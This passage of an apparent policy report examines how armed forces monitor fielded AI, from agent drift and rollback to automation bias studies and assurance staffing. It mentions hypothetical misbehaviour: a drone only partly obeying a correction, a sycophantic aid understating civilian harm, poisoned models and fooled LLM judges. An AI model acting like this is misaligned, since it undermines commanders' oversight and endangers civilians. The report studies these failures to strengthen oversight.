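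Even with a full log, it can be hard to tell whether the agent has changed. Agents vary from run to run, so testers first have to repeat the same task from the same starting memory to learn how much variation is normal. Richard and colleagues describe keeping a frozen copy of the agent as accepted and feeding it a sample of live inputs. If the fielded agent chooses a different road from the frozen copy, its memory may be the reason. Engineers can investigate by replaying the recorded run and altering one remembered item at a time. But the difference may be an improvement, because the fielded agent may have learned that the road the frozen copy chose is mined.

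The same example shows why rollback is harder for agents. Restoring Monday's memory would remove a false belief that the agent picked up on Tuesday, but it would also remove what the agent knows about the minefield. Deleting only the false belief may not be enough, since the agent may have copied it into summaries or passed it to other agents. Engineers need a record of where each belief spread, and Richard and colleagues suspect that few fielded systems keep one.

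Sahoo also proposes measuring whether agents obey corrections. In an invented mission, eight drones watch a river crossing and an enemy feeds them false sensor data. The commander orders them to disregard the false target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere, so it scores 0.4 out of 1 for compliance. The overall score is the worst of six such measures. As it falls, the system limits the drones first to actions they can undo and finally to a safe behaviour chosen in advance.

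Taking the worst measure is sensible, because good communications don't make up for a drone that ignores orders, but the thresholds have no field data to support them. A safe behaviour is also easier to define for some jobs than for others. A surveillance drone can fly home, but an agent dispatching ambulances can't simply stop, so people have to be ready to take over.

### What to automate

Software should record, count and compare, but most decisions that depend on the mission's purpose need a person who knows that purpose.

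| Task | Software | Person who knows the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | Compares new data with the acceptance data | Judges whether the change matters |
| Accuracy | Draws the sample and counts errors | Labels the sample |
| Alarms | Applies the threshold and alerts the named person | Decides how much error the mission can bear |
| Changes in an agent | Compares it with the frozen copy and replays runs | Judges whether the new behaviour is right |
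| Fallback | Blocks an action or restores a version | Chooses what work to give up |

Language models can read agent logs far faster than people can, but the research that Richard and colleagues review gives reasons for caution about giving them part of the work in the right-hand column. In the first expert-labelled comparison of these automated judges, none did well on every type of task. Rewording a judge's instructions can change its verdict even if the meaning stays the same. In one experiment, altering an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the rate of wrongly favourable verdicts by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues consider these judges better suited to exploring logs and deciding what people should look at first than to certifying that an agent behaved well.

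Labelling is probably the easiest human task to share out. A weekly sample of 79 images takes about six and a half hours at five minutes an image. Several imagery analysts can split that work between them, and they don't need to know how the model was built.

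## What non-specialists can detect

An analyst who labels that weekly sample knows they are checking the aid and does not see its answer first. Noticing an error during a shift is harder, because the answer is already on the screen and the analyst has other work to do. The case for a wider pool depends on people noticing errors under these harder conditions. Experiments with soldiers, trainee officers and doctors give some idea of how often they do, and knowing about AI helps less than one might expect.

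### Knowing about AI and catching a fault

AI literacy means knowing how AI systems work and fail. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) explains what military staff without technical training should understand. A model gives the answer that its training data makes most likely, which is often but not always the true one. Staff should also know what to ask about a number. In one of the paper's examples, an inspection model is right about 95% of images, but each item needs 30 images, so the model would get at least one image wrong for about 79% of items.

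Imagery analysts and supply clerks already have the subject knowledge to spot some AI errors. Suppose a language model drafts an order of battle, a list of an enemy's units with their strength and positions, and puts 400 tanks in a mountain valley whose only road is a dirt track. An intelligence sergeant can see at once that this is implausible. Other errors take even less knowledge to spot. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a riddle that states that a surgeon is a boy's father, then asks how the two are related. A model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, because that is the answer to the many similar riddles on the web.

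A person can have both kinds of knowledge and still miss a particular fault. Suppose the brigade's aid overlooks vehicles under camouflage nets. An analyst may know that models fail on unfamiliar objects and be excellent at recognising lorries, yet never look at the part of the image where the aid drew no box. Catching this fault takes a habit of searching the unmarked areas, and the time to do it. CSIS's *Help Wanted* recommends that soldiers practise spotting where an operation breaks an algorithm's assumptions. To find out whether the practice had worked, instructors would have to plant known faults in an exercise and count how many the trainees found, since an exam about AI would not show this.

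*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a similar experiment, run in Pakistan in 2025. In it, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73% on average and the other group 85%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the affected three by about 28 points.

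Every doctor had the training, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. No group worked without AI either, so part of the gap may come from good advice that the first group never received. But 20 hours of AI literacy training did not make these doctors reliable at catching errors in their own field.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. In an error of omission, they fail to act because the software raised no alarm, like the analyst who never looks outside the boxes. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when there is good reason to think it better than one's own judgement. A force has to worry about both, because someone who rejects every output will never be misled by a fault but will also get no benefit from the system.

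The best-known military experiment on this is now mainly of historical interest. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

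People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. If they are right, a short introductory course could make some novices more likely to defer to a machine. However, the survey compared people who already had different backgrounds in AI and did not test the effect of training.

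The participants also did little better than chance at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. Most of them had almost no knowledge they could use to judge the advice. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers about 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

### Cadets, gunners and targeting staff

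Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough detail to check the advice, cadets followed the AI's advice about 8% of the time when it was wrong, and the public about 18%, after adjusting for age, sex, attitudes to AI, AI background and practice scores. As a share of all trials in those rounds, including those where the advice was right, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and the public in 9.0%.

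It is hard to tell what made the cadets better. Neither AI background nor practice scores had a significant effect in that analysis. West Point teaches military decision-making and the use of AI, but it also selects its students. The public took the survey three years before the cadets did, and fewer than half of the cadets whom the course director invited completed it. Another reason not to apply the 8% to real operations is that participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst's screen usually shows the box from the start.

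The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials and the public in 45%. These figures probably overstate their distrust. The number of trials analysed is close to the total for easy trials with AI advice, so the analysis seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested as when they were told it was still in testing. Members of the public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. An armed force should want officers who pay attention to test evidence, but here the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. People who rely on a claim about testing will be misled when the claim is false.

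An Australian study found that AI had little influence on trainee officers' decisions about whether to shoot. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, put 81 trainees in the position of a gunner protecting a patrol by remote control. Each watched 12 short films in which someone appeared with a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera, and decided whether to shoot. Labels like those from an image-recognition system were right, wrong or absent. The labels made no significant difference to the decisions of either the 54 trainees who saw clear footage or the 27 who saw a dimmer, blurred version.

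Reassuringly, the wrong labels did not mislead the trainees, but the right labels did not help them either. They needed help because one of the cameras had an unusual shape. For a figure in military clothing in the clear footage, the researchers' statistical model estimated a 94% chance of a correct decision if the figure held a rifle and 32% if it held that camera. Most trainees felt sure of their decisions even when they were wrong. The samples were too small to rule out a moderate effect of the labels. In one set of blurred films, replacing a wrong label with no label lowered the estimated chance of a correct decision from 87% to 70%, and even this 17-point drop was not statistically significant.

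The largest study of this kind found too little trust in AI. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close copy of a real targeting aid. They tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily on information from human intelligence officers than on information from the aid, especially if many civilians were at risk. More detailed information closed the gap. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but advises caution because this is a single study with clear limitations.

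The experiments have an important limitation: they measured whether people approved a strike, not whether they could tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Someone who approves fewer of a machine's targets may be rejecting sound ones as often as faulty ones. Surveys of trust are even less informative about detection. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, found that officers at two US war colleges trusted AI more when it was precise, served non-lethal purposes and left people some control. An officer can hold these sensible preferences and still miss an out-of-date record.

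### Expertise, explanations and confidence scores

The evidence that subject knowledge helps comes mostly from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

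The least experienced readers rated about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. The very experienced readers were therefore more than twice as likely to resist a bad suggestion, but they still misrated more than half of the images when the suggestion was wrong. Because the two groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, an armed force that tests its analysts only with a working system would not learn which of them can catch the system's errors.

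A smaller simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a stronger effect. Among 20 trainee radiologists, those further along in training had about a tenth the odds of automation bias. The sample was very small, and the trainees read written descriptions instead of images.

These radiologists could at least examine the evidence for themselves. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another medical review, reports that people defer to a system more as its output gets harder to check. An analyst can check a box around a lorry at a glance, but could need hours to check a target ranking drawn from many sources. Analysts will therefore probably defer more to the ranking, even if they are equally expert in both tasks.

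The same review finds that explanations from an AI system do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong answers. In an experiment with 457 US clinicians, published in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues showed some of them a deliberately biased model without explanations, and their diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 9.1 points among those who also saw which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on, even though the highlighted areas often had nothing to do with the diagnosis.

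The Israeli participants were more willing to approve strikes when they had more detail, which is good news only if the recommendations were sound. Detail probably helps people catch faults when they can check it. An analyst who sees "Latest photograph: June 2013" has reason to request a new one, but an analyst who sees "92% match with a military site" can only agree or disagree.

Confidence scores have a similar weakness, because they usually come from the model whose answer is in doubt. Stadelmann and colleagues note that engineers have methods for making scores more realistic, but that many commercial systems lack them and none eliminates confident errors. The brigade can use the weekly sample to check its aid's scores. If the aid gives 100 boxes a score of 90%, about 90 of them should contain vehicles. A good result would apply only to the conditions in the sample, and analysts most need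 a warning when those conditions change.

### How Patriot and Aegis crews learned to treat automation

Experiments last about an hour, but a crew may spend years learning how far to trust a machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two US air-defence systems with very similar automatic functions, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's ship-based Aegis. Both can identify an object on radar and, in their most automatic setting, fire at it unless a person intervenes.

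Army guidance from 2002 made that setting the default for Patriot, and critics said the training favoured rote drills over judgement. The Navy had several qualified sailors help identify each object, even when Aegis could do so by itself. A 1991 Navy training manual warned crews that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty, and told them to send as many aircraft as possible to take a look. If time was short and no correct reply came, they were to assume that the contact was an enemy.

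Patriot crews sometimes confirmed a wrong identification even in a mode that required a person to approve the launch. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. Breaking Defense, which quotes his conclusion, reports that the second of the 2003 shootdowns came after the Army had introduced measures to put people firmly in control. Those measures gave crews more authority, but crews could not quickly learn to use it well.

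The Navy's approach also failed. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner while fighting Iranian boats, killing all 290 people on board. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, whose training favoured human judgement, reported a descending military one.

A handful of accidents in two services is too little evidence to show which approach is safer, especially without a count of the decisions that each got right. But the comparison suggests that an organisation can push its people towards one kind of error or the other, and that a general instruction to distrust the machine is a weak safeguard.

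People also lose skills when automation does the work. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita cite Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice disrupted the speed readings, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall they did not recognise despite the warnings. Automatic protections had made stalls rare, so crews had little practice with them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect users of decision aids to lose skills similarly. If the brigade wants its analysts to find the vehicles the aid misses, it has to give them regular work without the aid.

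### Asking clinicians to hunt for faults

The CDAO has tried using non-specialists for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It began with a bias bounty, a contest that rewards people for finding bias. Akin Gump's *CDAO Launches First DOD AI Bias Bounty Focused on Unknown Risks* (2024) describes the first of two planned rounds, which ran from 29 January to 27 February 2024 and was meant to find unknown risks in language models.

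A later exercise used people who knew medicine. The non-profit Humane Intelligence ran it for the CDAO, as Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025) reported. More than 200 people took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services. They tested three popular language models on summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions. They made over 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases, according to the official announcement, reprinted in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*.

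That is about four findings each, which is encouraging. But the total counts potential problems, lumps dangerous doses together with clumsy phrases, and leaves out any problems that everyone missed. Participants also knew they were looking for faults and had time set aside to do it, while a clinician with a patient waiting has neither advantage. The exercise is good evidence that subject experts can find faults in an organised search, but much weaker evidence that they would notice the same faults during a normal working day.

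CDO Magazine's *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) reported that the department expected the exercise to produce benchmark data sets for judging future vendors and tools, and to shape its policies. Such benchmarks make good use of scarce expertise, because a problem found by one clinician can become a test for every later model. Creating them is separate from correcting the three models that the clinicians tested.

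### Thirty users and one fault

Weak detection by individuals would matter less if many people had a chance to catch the same fault. Suppose each of n users has a chance p of spotting it, and their chances are independent. The probability that at least one of them does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each user has a 10% chance of finding a fault, at least one of ten users will find it about 65% of the time, and at least one of 30 will find it about 96% of the time. This is a strong argument for a wider pool of users, but only if the assumptions behind the calculation hold.

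The formula assumes that all 30 people encounter the fault. But only one analyst may see a given drone image, so a wrong label on it would have just a 10% chance of being caught. The formula works better for a fault that recurs, such as an aid that always misses vehicles under nets.

Independence means that one person's miss doesn't make the next person's miss more likely. People who share an interface, a course or a boss are rarely independent. All the numbers in the table are invented. In every row, the average user has a 10% chance of spotting a fault.

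| What the 30 users share | Assumption | Chance that at least one finds the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Each has a 10% chance | 96% |
| An interface that hides half of all faults | 20% for a visible fault, zero for a hidden one | 50% |
| A training course | 31% for the three faults in ten that it covers, 1% for the rest | 48% |
| Trust in their team leaders | Five teams, each of which accepts its leader's verdict | 41% |
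| The same reaction to everything | Either all of them notice or none does | 10% |

Adding people helps little in some of these cases. With 60 users, the figure rises to 62% for the training course but stays at 50% for the interface, because nobody can see the hidden faults. A second course that covers different faults, or a display that reveals more faults, would help more than another 30 people.

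The British Post Office scandal is a real case of shared trust. A faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Each case was a chance to doubt the system, and if the judgements had been independent, they should have exposed the fault very early. But as Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe it, people kept accepting the system's errors rather than the much likelier explanation that hundreds of branch managers were not thieves. The system was not AI, but the same thing can happen with any software an organisation believes is infallible.

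A large pool can also make each member less careful. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know* warns that when many people share responsibility for a judgement, nobody fully owns it. If the 30 users all assume that someone else is checking, and each user's chance of noticing the fault drops from 10% to 2%, the pool will find it about 45% of the time. That is slightly less often than six users would find it if each kept a 10% chance.

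False alarms also increase with the size of the pool. Suppose the 30 users each handle 200 outputs a week, one output in 1,000 is wrong, and users mistakenly report 2% of the good ones. Six of the 6,000 weekly outputs will be wrong, and if users detect 10% of errors, they will report fewer than one of the six on average. They will also report about 120 good outputs. Training that raises detection to 20% but doubles the false alarms would leave the proportion of useful reports almost unchanged.

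An armed force can make its users' judgments more independent by having some of them record their own answer before they see the machine's or a colleague's. It can also draw users from different trades, since a driver, a medic and an imagery analyst are likely to miss different things.

### Where more observers help

Ordinary staff can therefore recognise some faults but not others. Having more people watch for faults is most useful when a single output reveals the error and the user has information that the system lacks. A medic may notice that a summary gives a dose in grams instead of milligrams, or a liaison officer may recognise that vehicles labelled hostile belong to an ally. Extra observers also help after a bad update, when a previously rare error suddenly appears on many screens.

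Non-specialists are less help when the fault is an omission, because nothing on the screen looks wrong. A commander can still have some analysts search a few images without the AI, but that is an organised check and doesn't depend on thousands of people being alert. Even a large number of casual observers are unlikely to sense a two-point drop in accuracy. A poisoned model also gives them nothing to notice until its trigger appears.

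Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a decision aid may be sycophantic, giving users the answer they want. It might, for example, understate the expected harm to civilians when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. They also note that people scrutinise an output less when it matches what they expected. Thirty commanders who all want to strike could each receive a reassuringly low estimate and see no reason to question it. A tester could expose the problem by submitting the same strike twice, once as a commander eager to attack and once as a commander looking for a reason not to, and comparing the two estimates.

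Users can sometimes help with a fault they cannot see. In 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers, because the battery's computer had lost precision after running too long without a restart. Ding (2024) recounts in *Machine Failing* that the specialists knew about this fault and had written a correction, but did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that anyone would leave the computer on for so long. The crews knew how long they had left it running, even though they could not see the timing error.

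## Institutional capacity: people, skills, access and time

Institutional capacity is an organisation's lasting ability to do a task. It requires people, the right skills, access to the system and its data, authority to act, and time. In the 1991 Patriot failure, specialists and crews each had part of the knowledge the Army needed, but the Army lacked the institutional capacity to use it.

Even with a policy and a toolkit, an armed force needs people to do the assurance work. CDAO's *Responsible AI* page offers toolkits for finding risks at every stage of a product's life. Yet the Marine Corps told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). A few experts bring a force closer to having capacity, but it loses their skills when they leave, and officers commonly change jobs every two or three years.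 A fair test of capacity is whether the work would still get done a year after the best person left.

The brigade's weekly check of 79 images can fail in five ways. If the brigade has no spare analysts, nobody labels the images. If the analysts lack skill, they may label a decoy as a lorry, just as the aid did. If the supplier's software deletes every image in which the aid found nothing, the analysts have no access to evidence of missed vehicles. If nobody has authority to restrict the aid, it stays in use after the check finds 13 errors. And if the analysts have no protected time, they will skip the check in busy weeks, when the enemy is more likely to have changed something. More of one resource seldom makes up for a lack of another; ten extra analysts, for example, still couldn't label deleted images.

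### Three posts out of ten

GAO's October 2026 report has the best public evidence on whether the US defence department has this capacity. The department authorised ten Responsible AI posts in 2023, including one for an AI ethicist, and had filled three by February 2026. CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. The department agreed with GAO's recommendation to address the shortage but had not acted on it by 22 October, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

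Seven vacancies are a serious loss to an office of ten, and they show that the centre is weak. But even ten people could not have overseen AI across a department of 3 million, and that was never their job. Components such as the armed services and defence agencies carry out the CDAO's guidance with their own staff, so we can infer little from the vacancies about how many specialists work elsewhere.

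The department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI had 64 lines of work, and CDAO records listed 29 as unfinished in April 2026. This count is a rough measure of progress because the lines differ so much in size. According to GAO, one of the first lines the components completed was designating or hiring people to lead their Responsible AI work. A component can do that by adding a title to someone's existing job, whereas building a monitoring tool could take years.

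The components also lost their main place to learn from each other. The Responsible AI Working Council, which has coordinated the work since 2021, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny reported that officials from four components told GAO they had run into problems during the gap that collaboration would have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble getting other components' practices while it was setting up its own oversight. That suggests wasted effort, though it doesn't show that anyone fielded a faulty system as a result. The council still has no charter that sets out its members' roles or how often it meets, and GAO warns that it could stop meeting again.

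GAO also surveyed ten components, from the Army to Cyber Command, about one AI use each. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, but only seven had done the same for oversight activities, so at least two had a body without defined work. According to EconoTimes, four officials said no requirements for their system matched the department's Responsible AI tenets. Six components had identified risks in operational use, and they may be better off than the four that had not, since they have at least looked for risks.

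The survey has limits beyond its small, unrepresentative sample. It relied on one official's answers about each system, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage. It also ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, ending four months before GenAI.mil opened. The answers can show what kinds of gap exist, but not how common those gaps are now.

Hiring specialists would not fix two of the gaps, because they are about access. Tools were missing on classified networks, and the Air Force got too little information about the data, algorithms or characteristics of companies' proprietary models.

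### Specialists in the rest of the department

The department has no full count of its AI specialists or of the posts that need them. GAO found that by 2023 the department had written descriptions of AI work roles but had not made anyone responsible for marking them in its personnel databases. A brigade commander could therefore have a sergeant with a machine learning degree and not know it. The department later planned to finish the marking by September 2026 and the remaining steps by March 2027, and said it needed more money to do so. GAO still listed its workforce recommendations as open in May 2026, according to Bot Mutiny.

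The US Department of Defense has nearly 10,000 testers, about 80% of them civilians, according to the *Test and Evaluation Workforce Report* (2025) from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. That is about one tester for every 300 people in the department, but they test everything it buys, including ships, radios and payroll software. Their standard training is not about AI. It includes 40 hours of basic courses and 133 hours at the next level, and 64 of those 173 hours cover how the department buys systems. Testers can add specialist credentials, but only one of 17 was complete in July 2025, and it covered statistical methods. By February 2026, several were available and more than 15 were in development, according to the same office's *Technical Workforce Highlight* (2026).

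Meanwhile the department shed 78,000 civilian employees in 2025, more than 10% of the total, with little analysis of the effects, according to Defense One's *Ready, fire, aim* (2026). A 10% cut spread evenly across the workforce would have removed about 800 testers. The real number could be much higher or lower. People with skills that companies want may find it easier to leave. GAO recommended that the department collect lessons from the cuts. The department agreed, but the recommendation is still open.

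The second premise of the argument for a wider pool was that specialists are too few to be present where faults appear. This is true on any plausible count. If one tester in 20 knew how to test AI, there would be 500 such testers, or one for every 6,000 people. But the shortage could also be a reason to hire more specialists. To choose between widening the pool and hiring specialists, an armed force has to know how much of the work needs a specialist.

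### Staffing a brigade

Suppose a brigade has 4,000 people. Rogelberg reported in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (2026) that under half of the department's employees were using its AI tools in June 2026, so assume that 2,000 people in the brigade use some form of AI. About 200 of them rely on four systems that matter in operations: the image aid, a supply forecaster, a program that predicts when vehicles will break down, and a language model that summarises intelligence reports. The workload figures below are invented, except for 79, which is the sample size needed for a good chance of noticing a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%.

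| Weekly work | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Checking image labels | 79 outputs, 5 minutes each | 6.6 |
| Checking supply forecasts | 79 outputs, 6 minutes each | 7.9 |
| Checking breakdown predictions | 79 outputs, 10 minutes each | 13.2 |
| Checking intelligence summaries | 79 outputs, 20 minutes each | 26.3 |
| Sorting users' reports of odd results | 50 reports, 12 minutes each | 10 |
| Retesting after an update | One system a week | 8 |
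| Maintaining logs, teaching colleagues, dealing with suppliers | | 6 |
| Total | | 78 |

Checking outputs takes 54 of the 78 weekly hours, and it needs analysts, supply clerks and mechanics more than AI specialists. A machine-learning engineer could not tell whether a gearbox was about to fail. If 54 of the 200 regular users each gave an hour a week, they would cover the checks using less than 1% of the 200 users' working time. Even an armed force with plenty of specialists would need many ordinary staff for this work, and that is a better reason to widen the pool than the vacancies at headquarters. This reasoning supports scheduled checks, but it gives no reason to expect the other 1,800 users to catch much.

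The remaining 24 hours of work require someone trained in testing. One officer could do it, assuming exercises, fitness training and other duties leave 30 hours a week free, six more than the work needs. If a bad update triples the number of reports for a week, the work rises to 44 hours and the officer ends the week 14 hours behind. Catching up then takes more than two normal weeks.

The officer will also be away at times for leave, courses and sickness. If these absences take up a fifth of the year, the brigade has nobody in the job for about ten weeks. A trained deputy with the same rate of absence would cut that to about two weeks if the two were away at random times, and to less if they planned their leave and courses around each other. Sending both on the same exercise would leave the job uncovered.

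In combat, nobody will have 54 hours a week to spare. The brigade could check each system once every four weeks, which would reduce the weekly average to 13.5 hours, but a bad update might then run for almost a month before anyone drew a sample. The brigade would do better to check a system whenever the supplier changes it or the brigade moves, because old evidence is most likely to stop applying then. The staff should agree on these priorities in peacetime. Otherwise they will probably drop the longest check first, which here is the check on intelligence summaries.

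The department's three million people would make 750 groups of 4,000, though many of these would be offices or depots with different needs. Giving each group an officer and a deputy would take 1,500 people. The existing testing courses, without those on buying systems, take 109 hours. Adding about 40 hours on AI would bring the training to roughly 150 hours each, or 225,000 hours in all. Giving all three million people one hour of AI training would take 3 million hours, about 13 times as much. An hour might teach people where to send a report, but it probably wouldn't teach them to spot errors, since the doctors who missed planted errors had received 20 hours.

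Training hours are also a poor measure of skill. A House draft of the 2027 defence bill would require people in critical purchasing jobs to demonstrate proficiency, and would bar the department from accepting a completed course as sufficient proof. *America’s Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?*, from the US policy group ARI, points out that the rule's force would depend on how rigorous a standard the department wrote. A good standard for the brigade's officer would be to find most of the faults an instructor had hidden in a set of outputs.

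### Where to put the trained people

The next table compares several ways an armed force could place its experts. It shows how much expert time each of the 750 groups would get per week if every full-time expert had 30 useful hours. The brigade needed 24. The numbers of posts are invented, except for the three and the ten.

| Design | Trained people | Time per group, per week |
|---|---|---|
| Central cell with three posts filled | 3 | 7 minutes |
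| Central cell with ten posts filled | 10 | 24 minutes |
| Reserve whose members serve two weeks a year | 500, part-time | 46 minutes on average |
| Hub of ten, plus five people in each of 40 commands | 210 | 8.4 hours |
| One officer in every group | 750 | 30 hours |
| Four engineers in every group | 3,000 | 120 hours |

A central cell is cheap, and seven minutes a week matters less if the cell sticks to faults that are the same everywhere. Suppose a language model favours force whenever there is a deadline. Ten experts with enough computing power can find this fault once, by running hundreds of simulations, and warn every headquarters that uses the model. No brigade could do this for itself. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a similar shared benchmarking hub, led by the CDAO and the Defense Innovation Unit.

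A central body can also stop the services from repeating each other's work. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an AI system that predicts faults in aircraft engines and that the Air Force has certified. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, its testers would not even have to read the Air Force's assurance case, because each service decides for itself how much evidence is enough. Courtney accepts that an engine and a turbine need different tests, and objects only to the different standards of proof. The 2026 defence act required the department to set up a team by June 2026 to write common standards for assessing models. Common standards would give the existing testers more time.

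A central cell never sees the brigade's forest, and it depends on so few people that one urgent project can occupy all of them. A small office easily drops one job to do another, as in the council's long gap.

Britain has something close to a hub. The Defence AI Centre writes guidance and runs communities where staff share what they have learned, and each of 17 organisations has a senior officer responsible for its adoption of AI. MOD divides its staffing task into three parts: recruiting outside experts, training some existing staff to a high level, and teaching everyone else enough to use AI responsibly. By October 2025, over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. In some, technical experts had been helping the senior officer on top of their main jobs. MOD reports that this worked well for select projects. But part-time help tends to run short as the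 number of AI projects grows, and the officers stressed in their statements the value of dedicated teams, particularly in larger organisations.

Hubs are good at finding faults too small for one unit to detect. Noticing a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% takes about 273 checks. Ten brigades that use the same model on similar ground could each check 28 images, which takes a little over two hours, and send the results to their command. The command would then have a good chance of seeing a drop that no brigade could have found alone. This fails if the brigades label their images by different rules, or if the command does not combine the results.

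CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wants military units to have a Responsible AI officer. In *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), it compares the job to that of the safety officers who already handle accidents. The officer would pass on new information, teach colleagues, document flaws and mistakes, and report incidents to a higher authority. CSET also wants operators of lethal systems to pass examinations, and units to renew their certification regularly. An officer in the unit is well placed to catch outdated records, a bad update or a move into unsuitable terrain.

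MOD calls this kind of officer a "model for success", citing early examples. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because MOD gives no figures for faults found or corrected, and its description of the job follows CSET's almost word for word. The obvious danger is that the job goes to a junior officer who already has three other jobs. In the brigade, an officer with five hours a week instead of 24 could sort only half of the users' reports and would have no time for anything else. CSET's comparison with safety officers is useful because commanders already accept that somebody needs time to prevent accidents even when there has been no accident.

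A more expensive option is to have engineers work alongside operators. Sweeney (2025), in *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, imagines an AI engineer who joins a fighter squadron. The engineer starts by automating schedules and paperwork, then moves on to fuel planning, and "red-teams" how the pilots use each tool, looking for misuse and unintended behaviour. The squadron first tries new tools where mistakes do little harm, so it would not test a new fuel planner on an ocean crossing. An engineer who watches pilots at work could notice a poor fit between crew and machine that would not appear in any log, and might fix it within days.

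The engineer in Sweeney's example is hypothetical, and the supporting evidence comes mostly from how earlier technologies such as electricity spread through economies. An engineer who builds a tool is also a poor judge of its faults, and when that engineer moves to another base, the squadron may be left with a fuel planner that nobody understands. Even a quick fix can be delayed by the Air Force's process for approving software on its networks, which Courtney says takes three to six months. Finally, 3,000 engineers is a very large number for services that are still setting up AI careers.

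It would cost much less to send a few operators to the developers for several months. An analyst sitting beside the people who wrote the scoring rule could have told them that rewarding confirmed targets would fill the list with parked lorries. Such a posting catches bad objectives before anyone fields the system. But the analyst cannot stay too long, because after two years away from a unit their knowledge of its work will also be out of date.

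A reserve suits rare and difficult investigations, such as checking whether an enemy has poisoned a model. In June 2026 the White House ordered the government to create an AI reserve of outside experts. ARI supports the idea but notes that the order came with no money from Congress and might not outlast the administration. It wants Congress to establish a reserve whose members already hold security clearances, since an expert who has to wait months for clearance can't help in a crisis. Reservists would arrive only after somebody else had noticed a problem. Some would also work for the companies that supply the models, which might need them at the same time in a war.

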